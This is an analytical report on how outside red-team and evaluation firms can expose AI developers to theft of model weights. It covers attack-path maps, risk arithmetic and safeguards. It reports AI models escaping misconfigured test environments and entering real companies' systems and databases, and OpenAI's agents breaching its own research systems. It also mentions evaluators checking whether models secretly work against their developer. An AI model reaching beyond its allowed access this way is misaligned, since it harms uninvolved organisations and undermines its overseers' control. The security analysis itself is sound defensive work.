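In May 2026 thieves reached two OpenAI employees' devices through free software components that programmers routinely install. AI developers also deliberately give outsiders access to test their defences or their models. The security firm SpecterOps attacks OpenAI's systems with the company's permission, and Irregular measures how well new models can hack. Both firms have information that would be useful to spies.

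### SpecterOps and OpenAI

Many early staff at SpecterOps, an American firm, had studied how attackers use PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. OpenAI said in March 2025 that SpecterOps was continuously running simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate and cloud environments and on its production environment, which runs the services customers use. SpecterOps (2026) confirmed the relationship in April 2026, when it named OpenAI among the organisations where it had worked with red teams and defenders.

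SpecterOps has also had access to OpenAI's models for cybersecurity work since April 2026, through a programme for vetted defenders. In June it joined a second programme, under which it is connecting the models to its own products. It also signed OpenAI's public call for stronger cyber defence (Frank, 2026, *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*). SpecterOps therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whose weaknesses it looks for.

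Neither company seems to have published the contract's price or length, the number of testers, or how long SpecterOps keeps its findings. The word "continuous" suggests that the testers return often, so they probably have several rounds of findings. They may also keep accounts at OpenAI between exercises, which an ordinary red team would not. They have probably looked for routes to the model weights, since the weights are an obvious target for a state attacker and production systems must load them to answer customers.

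No breach of SpecterOps appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because FireEye did not detect its own intruders for months.

### How an attack-path map works

SpecterOps is best known for BloodHound, a program that maps how an intruder could move through an organisation's accounts and computers. It has a free version, which attackers can also use. PuppyHound, one of the tools stolen from FireEye, was a modified version of the program that collects BloodHound's data.

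BloodHound treats a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is an account, a group of accounts, a computer or a store of data. A line from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over or read the second. The lines have a direction, since an administrator can control an employee's laptop but the employee normally can't control the administrator's. An attack path is a chain of lines from something an intruder could easily take over to something valuable.

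Here is an invented path at an invented AI developer:

```
recruiter's laptop
  1 → recruiter's account on the code-hosting site
  2 → careers-page project
  3 → shared build server
  4 → "deploy" account
  5 → cloud storage holding the model weights
```

1. The recruiter stays logged in to the site where the company keeps its code, so anyone who controls her laptop can act as her there.
2. Her account can edit the careers page, because recruiters used to update the job adverts themselves.
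3. The company builds the careers page on the same server as its research software. Somebody who can change the project can make that server run their instructions.
4. The server holds a key to the deploy account, which copies finished programs into the company's cloud storage.
5. An engineer in a hurry once gave the deploy account permission to read everything in that storage, and the research team later put the weights there.

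None of these steps needs a software flaw, so a scanner that looks for missing updates would find nothing. Each permission also made sense when it was granted. SpecterOps describes similar real paths, such as a developer's account whose permissions expose the build system's secrets. LiteLLM lost its publishing keys in March 2026 partly because its scanner and its keys shared a build environment.

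The number of paths grows quickly. If 1,000 laptops can each reach 100 servers, each server holds keys to 100 accounts, and each account can open 100 stores of data, there are 1,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 paths, or a billion. SpecterOps (2026) wrote in a June post that a large company may have billions of paths.

A defender can close many attack paths at once, because many of them share a link. In the invented company, 400 employees might be able to edit some project that the shared server builds, which gives each of them a path to the weights through the deploy account. Stopping that account from reading the weights would close all 400 paths, while correcting the recruiter's permissions would close only one. Frank calls these shared links choke points, and suggests that a company's board should ask how many dangerous paths to its most important assets the security team has eliminated.

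Deciding which paths to close first is harder than finding them. An intruder may avoid the shortest path because it crosses a server the security staff watch closely, and take a longer one through an old machine that nobody remembers. SpecterOps says its red team makes this judgement on every job. A program that looked only at the shape of the graph would often misjudge which path an intruder would take.

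### What a map of an AI developer would contain

A BloodHound map of a real developer would show its accounts, computers and groups, who administers which machines, where people are logged in, and which servers hold keys to which accounts. Somebody would also have marked the valuable targets, including where the company keeps its weights. BloodHound records that a key exists and what it opens, but does not normally collect the key itself. A thief with only the map would still have to break into a first machine and collect each key along the way.

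A red team's file would add the testers' findings to the map, and might include screenshots or logs with working passwords in them.

Parts of the map could stay accurate for years. SpecterOps wrote that decisions made five years ago persist in networks nobody fully understands any more, and that many organisations could not accurately describe their own networks. The firm sells the remedy, so it may exaggerate the problem. If it is right, a thief with a recent map might understand parts of the developer's network better than the developer's staff do.

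SpecterOps has not said that it keeps a map of OpenAI's systems. Its testers would almost certainly need to make one to work there for long, but they may keep it on OpenAI's machines rather than their own.

### Irregular and the models it tests

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in August 2026 that the company had about 35 employees and had been valued at $450 million when it raised money in 2025. It tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, usually before they go on sale. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of AI developers' answers to a safety survey, OpenAI said that Pattern Labs and other outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to release.

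Most of this work measures how well a model can hack. Irregular builds a simulated company network, hides information in it and tells the model to find it. The company runs thousands of these simulations for each new model, typically within 48 to 72 hours. The developers switch off some of the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking, to learn what it could do without them.

SpecterOps's findings describe OpenAI's network, while Irregular's describe what a model can do and take much less access to produce. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that ran on separate machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data. A spy who broke into Irregular would be more likely to find test results, test scenarios and perhaps a way to use an unreleased model with its safeguards off. These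 would be worth stealing, but they would not show the spy how to reach the model's weights.

Irregular may have closer access than this in some cases. Sequoia, one of its investors, wrote that the firm embeds itself inside AI developers and has "unprecedented access" to them, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Investors tend to describe the companies they back favorably, and Sequoia did not explain what that access involved.

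### The test environments that were open to the internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one of its test environments and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve Irregular, but it prompted Anthropic to start a review of its own records on 23 July, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's tests and got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

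Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In one scenario, Irregular had also given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of that company's data.

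Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything. Irregular then told the other developers. OpenAI (2026) said it heard on 29 July, and that Irregular had paused the tests.

| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
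| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | The week of 3 August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Six weeks before Google's statement, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, had asked the firm whether the problem had affected any other clients, and a spokesperson declined to answer. If the dates are right, Irregular already knew about Google's case when the spokesperson declined to answer.

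A configuration error let the models reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Unlike in the thefts from FireEye and BePrime, nobody has reported that a spy or other outsider got into Irregular or stole anything from it. The people harmed were at companies that had no connection with the tests and had not agreed to them.

Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It acknowledged that either side could have caught the error by checking the machines' internet connections beforehand or by watching the logs while the tests ran. Neither did so for about three months.

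### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It said that the incidents came from one test scenario, and that its staff normally check whether an invented company name belongs to somebody but this time missed a little-known web address because of "human oversight". It said it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached or any customer's data leaked.

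The firm gave two reasons for not noticing the incidents earlier. Logs from a hacking test are full of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious activity raises alarms about nearly everything. The incidents also happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures are consistent with that rate. It found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although that total may include runs that did not use Irregular's environments.

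The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security specialists were unimpressed and noted that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the firm treated a shared cause as if it meant a single incident. He also complained that it gave no dates, so outsiders could not check anything. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that spotting this kind of activity was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

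Anthropic's account supports Woodward on the first point. It described three incidents, each in a different scenario, and only one involved the company name. Irregular's "single evaluation scenario" can't account for all three, though one faulty setting might.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three reasons for the clash of names: its staff had made a mistake, the address was hard to find, and new addresses can appear after somebody has designed a test. He argued that the firm's plan to recheck names regularly would directly address only the third. That seems a little harsh, since a second check may catch what the first one missed. His criticism of the assurance that no customer had suffered a breach was stronger, because the customers were the AI developers, not the companies whose systems the models had entered.

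The Record added that Irregular had not said whether it had notified those companies. Irregular wrote in its post that it had made sure they knew. But it also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from all the customers concerned, and Google did not comment publicly until September.

In November Lahav said at a Bloomberg event in London that human error and time pressure caused the problem, and that his staff fixed it the same day, presumably the day they learned of it. The time pressure is believable because Irregular gives itself a short turnaround for each model. If the developers set the deadlines, they share responsibility for that pressure.

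### One supplier, four developers

Irregular had about 35 employees, and its mistake affected four of the world's largest AI developers. If each developer had built its own test environment, four separate teams would have had to make the same error for all of them to be affected. Trivy's users faced the same problem because they relied on a shared scanner.

The developers have few alternatives to Irregular. According to Globes, CNBC counted it among the few organisations able to run advanced hacking tests on AI models, along with METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for safety risks. Nevo said in September that Irregular had lost no clients and had grown to 50 employees, Globes reported in *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. OpenAI said publicly that it would continue the partnership.

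The testers responded mainly by restricting internet access. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut it off entirely for the models it tests (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and described further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Actual attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what the model can do.

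Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had trouble. It had deliberately given models internet access in a separate set of tests, and in July some of them acted against real people and services. Its own security monitoring caught the activity within days, much faster than Irregular or Anthropic had caught theirs. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening access and adding live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

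A normal penetration-testing contract lists the targets, the excluded systems, and the rules for keeping and destroying evidence. It assumes that the test environment works as both sides believe. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposed that a tester should also record which configuration each run used, so that it can tell a client months later whether a newly discovered fault affected that client's tests. The same record would help after a theft, when each client would want to know whether its files were stolen.

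### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the developers promised to give outsiders longer and broader access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promise as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

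On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Unlike the accord, which is voluntary, Illinois's audit law for AI developers can be enforced by the state.

Anthropic moved first, giving desks, company equipment and internal tools to six people from METR by 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that they could see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, apart from a few categories such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of detail. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological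 risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By the end of that month the two companies' most detailed plans were these:

| Evaluator | Developer | Announced plan |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people on site, with access similar to an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, to see whether models could secretly work against their developer |
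| METR | OpenAI | A study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a second study of its monitoring under discussion |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site from early December, to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, said so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI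 was retreating from the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves members of some of the teams and can choose which employees they speak to.

Some of the rules that critics dislike also make theft less likely. OpenAI checks Transluce's staff for security risks as well as conflicts of interest, which is a reasonable precaution against spies posing as researchers. Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, so most of what they see should stay on machines that OpenAI controls. But OpenAI could also use the checks to keep out an awkward critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

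Anthropic decided to withhold the design of its models from evaluators by default. It feared leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It can share the design after an internal review if an assessment needs it. METR also limits the risk by preventing its researchers on other Anthropic projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would follow. More evaluators would find more, but they would also add logins that somebody could try to steal.

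The evaluators mostly study how models behave and whether the developer's monitoring would detect a problem. None of the announced plans includes testing whether a foreign state could steal the weights. Private red teams still do that work, and their contracts are much less public than Transluce's.

The evaluators will still handle sensitive material. OpenAI has said they may use source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, depending on the assessment. METR's agreed access includes sampling from checkpoints, which means giving them prompts and reading the answers, and doesn't require a copy of the weights.

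Their reports could reveal weaknesses too. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. During that time, a report would be as useful to a thief as a red team's findings. Transluce has agreed to give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee that oversees OpenAI, so at least one full copy will exist outside the team that wrote it.

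## What a stolen red-team file would mean for an AI developer

The thieves in these cases took very different things, and only some are known to have used them.

| Case | What the thieves took | Who they were | Known later use | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Secret material for login tokens, probably the seeds | China, according to the NSA's director | An attack on Lockheed Martin | Three days after discovery |
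| NSA, about 2013 | Hacking tools, including EternalBlue | Unknown | WannaCry and NotPetya | About three years after the reported loss |
| Kaspersky, 2015 | Probably research and current investigations | Israel, according to press reports | None | Two to three months after discovery |
| CIA, 2016 | Hacking tools | An employee | Publication by WikiLeaks | About a year after the theft |
| FireEye, 2020 | About 60 red-team tools | The SVR | None | About two weeks after discovery |
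| Mimecast, 2021 | A certificate for customers' Microsoft accounts | The SVR | Attacks on a few customers | Within two weeks of Microsoft's warning |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Emails, some with passwords or keys in them | The SVR | Entry to source code and internal systems | A week after discovery |
| F5, 2025 | Source code and notes on unfixed flaws | A state F5 did not name | Unproven, though attackers later exploited two F5 flaws | 67 days after discovery |
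| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | Passwords and keys from up to 2,500 organisations | TeamPCP, a criminal group | Keys stolen through Trivy opened LiteLLM within five days | The same day, for LiteLLM |
| BePrime, 2026 | Client test reports and network keys, according to a journalist | An unidentified criminal | Publication on a crime forum | Unclear |
| CrowdSec, 2026 | About 170 code repositories | Unknown | Somebody tried one stolen key | About four months after the theft |

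BePrime is the only firm that may have lost full test reports on its clients, and it disputes this. No thief is publicly known to have used a stolen test report to break into the company it described. A spy who did so would keep quiet, and the victim might never find out how the spy knew where to break in. Estimates of the risk to an AI developer therefore have to rely on what such a file would contain and on thefts of similar material, such as the notes stolen from F5.

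### Why the findings would matter most

Model weights are hard to steal partly because the files are so large. RAND, an American research organisation, assumed in its 2024 report on protecting weights that a leading model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it slow and easier to notice. It recommends limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In one of its examples, a server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size, because a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. A tenth of a one-terabyte model would still take about 28 years.

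Such a limit does not protect a second copy of the weights on a server without one. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise complete protection. A good red team would look for such a copy and record where it was. Its file might also show how much data the testers moved before the security staff noticed, and whether they set off a honeypot, a decoy such as a fake copy of the weights. RAND wants most employees to be unaware of honeypots, although many of the experts it consulted doubt that honeypots work.

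A thief who wanted the model weights would therefore gain most from the findings, especially if the file also included what the testers had learned about the developer's monitoring. RAND recommends that a developer have at least two independent layers of defence, and that testers attack each one separately and report a failure in either. A file from such a test could describe a way through both layers, even if the testers had never got through both in a single attempt.

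Standing access would be quicker to use than the findings, because a thief with a tester's working account could log in directly. But the developer would normally close the account when the exercise ended, and the findings would outlast it. The thief could also act on the findings from a machine that nobody connects with the tester.

The tools in a stolen red-team file would matter least, so FireEye's loss is the mildest version of this kind of theft. FireEye could warn everyone at once by publishing detection rules. A firm whose findings were stolen could not publish them without revealing its clients' weaknesses to other attackers. If the SVR had copied FireEye's consulting records, the company might have had to warn hundreds of clients privately, and the SVR might already have been inside some of their networks.

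A developer cannot cancel a copied model the way Mimecast cancelled its certificate. Testers may also hold other valuable material, such as the developer's code, which RAND recommends giving them. In a later report, RAND notes that the know-how behind AI progress is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A breach at the tester could expose some of that know-how even if the weights stayed safe.

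### How many weaknesses are open at once

The number of weaknesses a thief could use on a given day depends on how many the testers find and how long repairs take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers report 40 findings a year, spread evenly:

```
open findings = findings per year × days to repair ÷ 365

90 days:  40 × 90 ÷ 365 = about 10
30 days:  40 × 30 ÷ 365 = about 3
```

Repairing three times as fast cuts the number by two-thirds, with no change in the testing or in the tester's security.

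The average can mislead if the findings arrive together. If one exercise produced all 40, about ten would still be open on an average day of the year, but a thief who copied the report the day the testers finished it would get all 40. A spy already reading a tester's email would therefore have reason to wait for the report.

If each repair took 18 weeks, about 14 findings would be open at a time. An EU bank may have that long before its repair plan is even due.

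The number of open findings is only a rough guide to the danger. Most routes to the model weights require several weaknesses in a row, so ten findings may not include a complete route. But one of them may be a shared weakness, such as an account with excessive permissions, that opens hundreds of routes.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that delay is becoming more dangerous because groups of AI agents can exploit weaknesses long before a process that relies on people can find and patch them. OpenAI sells AI models for security work, so it has an interest in saying this. But in July 2026 its own agents got into its research systems by combining several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and leaked passwords, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

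### When a tester adds more risk than it removes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer with no outside testers has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. Testing and the repairs that follow cut this by 30 per cent, to 7 per cent. But the testing firm has a 20 per cent chance of a breach that year, and a breach gives the thief a working route to the weights 25 per cent of the time.

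The tester then adds a risk of 20 per cent × 25 per cent, or 5 per cent. The developer keeps its weights only if the thieves fail both by their own efforts and through the tester's file:

```
total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.20 × 0.25)
           = 1 − 0.93 × 0.95
           = about 11.7%
```

The developer would have been safer without the test. If a breach gave the thief a working route only 5 per cent of the time, the total would be about 7.9 per cent and the test would be well worth having. The test makes the developer safer as long as that chance is below about 16 per cent.

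The speed of repairs largely determines where a developer falls in that range. Suppose the testers find one complete route each year, and a thief copies their file at some random time in the year after that. A route that takes 90 days to close is still open on about 25 per cent of those days. The table applies the same reasoning to other repair times:

| Days to close the route | Chance that the stolen route still works | Total yearly risk |
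|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 8% | 8.5% |
| 59 | 16% | 10.0%, the same as without testing |
| 90 | 25% | 11.7% |
| 126 (18 weeks) | 35% | 13.5% |

With these numbers, the developer needs to close the route within about two months to gain anything from hiring the firm.

The calculation assumes that the two ways of losing the weights are independent, so that a thief's success by one doesn't change the chance of success by the other. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since the same intelligence service may be trying both, but the error is limited. With risks of 7 and 5 per cent, the total must be between 7 per cent, if the file only helped thieves who would have succeeded anyway, and 12 per cent, if it only helped thieves who would otherwise have failed. A spy who turns to the tester after failing to get into the developer is closer to the second case.

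The developer's starting risk has a much larger effect. If it were 50 per cent, testing would cut it to 35 per cent, and adding the tester's 5 per cent would bring the total to about 38 per cent. If it were only 2 per cent, testing would cut it to 1.4 per cent, but the tester would raise it to about 6.3 per cent. A poorly protected developer should therefore probably hire testers even if the testers' own security is mediocre, while a very well protected one can easily make itself less safe by doing so.

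The 30 per cent cut is the hardest number to replace with a real one, because nobody can count the thefts that testing prevented. A developer could estimate the others more easily, because it knows its own repair times and can inspect the testing firm.

### One tester shared by several developers

Irregular's faulty test environments affected four developers at once, and a theft from a shared testing firm could do the same. Suppose four developers each hire a different firm, and each firm has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year. At least one firm would have a breach in about 19 per cent of years, but all four would have one in the same year only about once in 160,000 years. If the developers shared one firm with the same risk, a breach would expose all four once in 20 years.

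On these numbers, sharing looks attractive in one respect, because a spy who would settle for any leading model has four chances of a breach if the firms are separate and only one if they share.

But a firm that holds four developers' weaknesses is a better target, so spies will put more effort into it. If the extra effort raised the firm's chance of a breach from 5 to 20 per cent, the developers would lose this advantage, because a theft would be about as likely as with four separate firms and the thief would get all four files. On the earlier assumptions, each developer's risk of losing its weights would rise from about 8.2 to 11.7 per cent.

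Sharing a security firm has benefits that these sums leave out. A firm with four large clients can afford better security than a firm with one, and when one client notices a problem, the others can benefit, as they did from Anthropic's discovery at Irregular.

EU financial law deals with a similar problem when banks that share a technology supplier arrange a joint test of it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires each bank to assess its own risks, and one designated bank must also assess the risks of involving several at once. The rule does not cover AI developers, but those sharing a testing firm could appoint one developer to ask the firm what a single intruder could reach.

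### Safeguards for the file

If a red team keeps its findings on the developer's own systems, there is no outside copy that the developer cannot protect. BePrime's clients had no control over whether its administrators used two-factor login, and the published list of clients included companies it no longer served. OpenAI has arranged for one of its evaluators, Transluce, to work on OpenAI's devices. A red team could also write its notes and report on the developer's devices and take nothing away.

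RAND recommends that any supplier with potential access to a developer's sensitive material have security as good as the developer's. A small firm would find this very hard. At the third of RAND's five security levels, the developer's security team has at least two dozen people, and at the fourth it has about 100. Irregular had about 50 employees in September 2026. A testing firm does not need to match the developer's staffing, and its employees are already security specialists. It would still have much less to protect if it kept no findings.

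The developer would still need to protect the file internally. F5's engineers kept their notes on F5's own systems, where intruders found them. The developer should store the findings separately from its ordinary documents and give access only to the people making the repairs. A CIA employee who stole copies of much of the material around the agency's best-protected folder apparently did not get the folder itself.

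Access that expires guards against people forgetting to revoke it. Intruders at CrowdSec, LiteLLM and Microsoft all used accounts or keys that would have stopped working if they had required renewal. At its third security level, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights or the code that protects them, that people renew their permissions periodically, and that no outside service have access to the weights. A firm that tests a developer continuously, as SpecterOps does at OpenAI, could have its accounts renewed for each exercise and disabled in between.

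If a developer repaired each weakness before anyone filed the report on it, a thief would get less than F5's intruders did. Testers could report a route to the weights on the day they find it and write the full account only after the developer has closed it. Sudden repairs may alert the security staff to a secret test and make it less realistic, but that seems a small drawback when the route leads all the way to the weights.

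The developer also needs to check that its fixes have taken effect. When OpenAI rechecked its own, it found a gap between the patches its engineers had accepted and those running across its machines. A report that marked such a weakness as closed would mislead the developer, and a thief could find it still open by trying it.

The repair plan needs the same protection as the report. Under the EU's rules, a bank's plan must describe each shortcoming, give the expected completion date for the repair and identify who is responsible for it. A thief with the plan would know how long each weakness was expected to last, and so which to use first.

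Dividing staff into separate teams limits what an attacker can reach with one stolen login. The CIA's reviewers found no such limits on access to most of the agency's hacking tools. The European Commission requires the staff who carry out a bank test to be separate from those who research the bank for it, even if one company employs both. The ECB adds that a firm should not use information from one client's test in its work for others. METR already separates its embedded team at Anthropic in a similar way. However, separation means testers learn less from each other, and a firm with a few dozen employees may not have enough people for it.

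If the tester gave prompt notice, the developer would have a chance to act before the intruders did. RSA told its customers within days, but its letter left out what they most needed to know. FireEye took about two weeks and was much more open. The European Commission includes "potential breach notification" in the testers' duties at the end of a test, but the regulation sets no deadline for it. A developer's contract could require a private warning within a day of the first suspicion, even if the firm did not yet know what the intruders had copied. To know whom to warn, the firm would need a record of which client's material was on which machine.

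A security firm can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, even if its contract requires prompt disclosure, and FireEye took months to notice its intruders. Until the firm notices, an AI developer that hired it is protected only by fixing the flaws the red team found quickly and by limiting what the firm stores.

The developer should also plan how to change whatever the testers mapped. Most of Mimecast's customers had switched to a new certificate within six days, whereas RSA had to make and ship new tokens. A developer could prepare to replace the keys and accounts that lead to the weights, move the weights to different storage, and change the thresholds that trigger alarms. After the theft of CrowdSec's code, its staff could change their thresholds because they already did so often.

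A company could hardly redesign its whole network after every suspected breach, but if many routes share a link, like the "deploy" account in the invented network, it can fix that link instead. It can't undo the exposure of other details, such as the staff names and contacts that COLD RELIC used to get into a second organisation.

### Rules for testing banks and advice for AI developers

Banks have much more experience of this arrangement than AI developers. In 2014 the Bank of England started CBEST, a scheme that tests financial firms with realistic attacks and relies on accredited testing companies. The ECB first published its TIBER-EU testing framework in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), only the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the Commission's regulation are legally binding. They set out what a test must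 achieve, while TIBER-EU explains how to carry one out.

RAND's voluntary recommendations for AI developers describe five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, and level 5 should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

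| | EU rules for bank tests | RAND's recommendations for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Outside testers for at least every third test, and for every test of a significant bank | Accredited outsiders at level 2, an elite outside team at level 3, and one with experience of foreign intelligence services at level 4 |
| Testers' qualifications | At least five references, a manager with five years' experience, and insurance against negligence and misconduct | A record of finding and exploiting flaws |
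| What the testers start with | Research on the bank, with help if they get stuck | The system's design and code, and employee logins |
| Testers' own security | Secure storage and disposal of what they collect | As good as the developer's, from level 3 |
| After the test | Delete captured passwords and keys, remove backdoors | No specific duties for testers |

RAND's testers get far more information than a bank's because an attacker may have an employee's help or may have studied the system for years. The extra information probably makes the test better, but it also makes the file more dangerous if stolen. RAND's measures for red teams cover what the testers should be able to do, but not what happens to their notes. Some of its general measures would apply. At level 4, for example, the developer treats details of how it protects the weights as sensitive, stores the relevant documents securely,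 and forbids staff to discuss them outside secure locations.

The EU's rules are stronger on cleaning up but weaker on the tester's own defences. The insurance they require would help a bank recover the cost of a crashed system, but it would not get an AI developer's stolen weights back. The authority overseeing a bank test can ask for the reports without sensitive information, so it can check the test without holding a list of the bank's weaknesses. That rule would suit AI developers particularly well if an outside body oversaw their tests.

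RAND consulted more than 30 experts, who largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others claimed that nothing could significantly hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to set out requirements for level 5.

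Dan Lahav, who helped write the recommendations, runs Irregular, as the firm mentions in its own *Securing AI Model Weights*, so he had a commercial interest in advice to hire outside testers. But he was one of six authors, and outside testing is ordinary security advice that banks follow too. A RAND newsletter listed it among the steps AI organisations could take right away, along with giving fewer people access to the weights.

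### Who should do the testing

Private firms have the widest experience because they attack many kinds of organisation each year, so they see mistakes that a developer's own staff have never met. They also gain little by hiding bad news, since clients pay them to find weaknesses. But a firm that takes on an AI developer as a client becomes of interest to state attackers, and a company of 50 people is unlikely to keep out an intelligence service that got into FireEye. Keeping the findings with the developer would remove much of this risk, though the testers would still remember some of what they learned.

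A government tester knows more about what foreign spies do. RAND wants testers at level 4 to have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and many people with that experience work or have worked for governments. It also expects that a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

Apart from theft, which both the NSA and the CIA have suffered, the most serious objection to letting a government agency run the tests is that the government may not want the weaknesses repaired. An agency that found a hidden route into a developer's systems might keep it secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, particularly if the developer had customers abroad or the government wanted the model for itself. A developer could reduce this danger by asking the agency for information about attackers and help with vetting, without letting it run the tests.

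An in-house team leaves no file at another company, knows the systems well and can help with the repairs. But the ECB at first recognised only tests by outsiders, because internal teams grow used to their own systems and may lack a fresh view. EU law now lets some financial firms use their own testers if the authority approves. The team needs a leader and at least two others, all employed at the firm for the past year, and a team that mixes employees with outsiders still counts as internal. The one-year requirement makes it harder to place a spy on the team at short notice, but it would not have stopped the CIA's thief, who was already a programmer at the agency.

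Developers can also have their own AI models do the testing. OpenAI's models map its systems, look for attack paths, reproduce the flaws they find and write fixes. People review the important changes. In a recent push involving more than 250 employees, OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It reported having to reverse only 0.53 per cent of the fixes. It also reported that 0.81 per cent of the flaw reports remaining after the models had tested them on running software were false alarms.

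No outsider has published a check of these figures, and they measure how well the process runs, not how many weaknesses it misses. The models reproduced only 19.5 per cent of the findings on running software. The rest weren't necessarily false, because some tests may have failed to run properly. Still, if models can cut repair times from months to days, that would make a stolen file less useful than most of the other safeguards would.

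But such a system also produces the file a thief would want. OpenAI gathered its findings into one shared backlog, and its models keep a map of the company's systems that they add to with each round. A spy who got into these records might learn more than they could from any private tester's report, and so might a misbehaving model. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research systems in July were also looking for weaknesses. OpenAI monitors its testing agents and runs them in temporary, isolated environments, which limits what a single agent can do, but the shared records have to last from one run to the next.

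An AI developer will probably need its own staff and models to search all the time and outsiders to check for what they miss. The EU requires firms that use their own testers to hire outsiders for every third test. Following that rule would leave far fewer files at other companies, but the tests are normally three years apart, so up to nine years could pass between outside checks. A developer's network can change completely in that time, so outsiders probably need to check it at least once a year.
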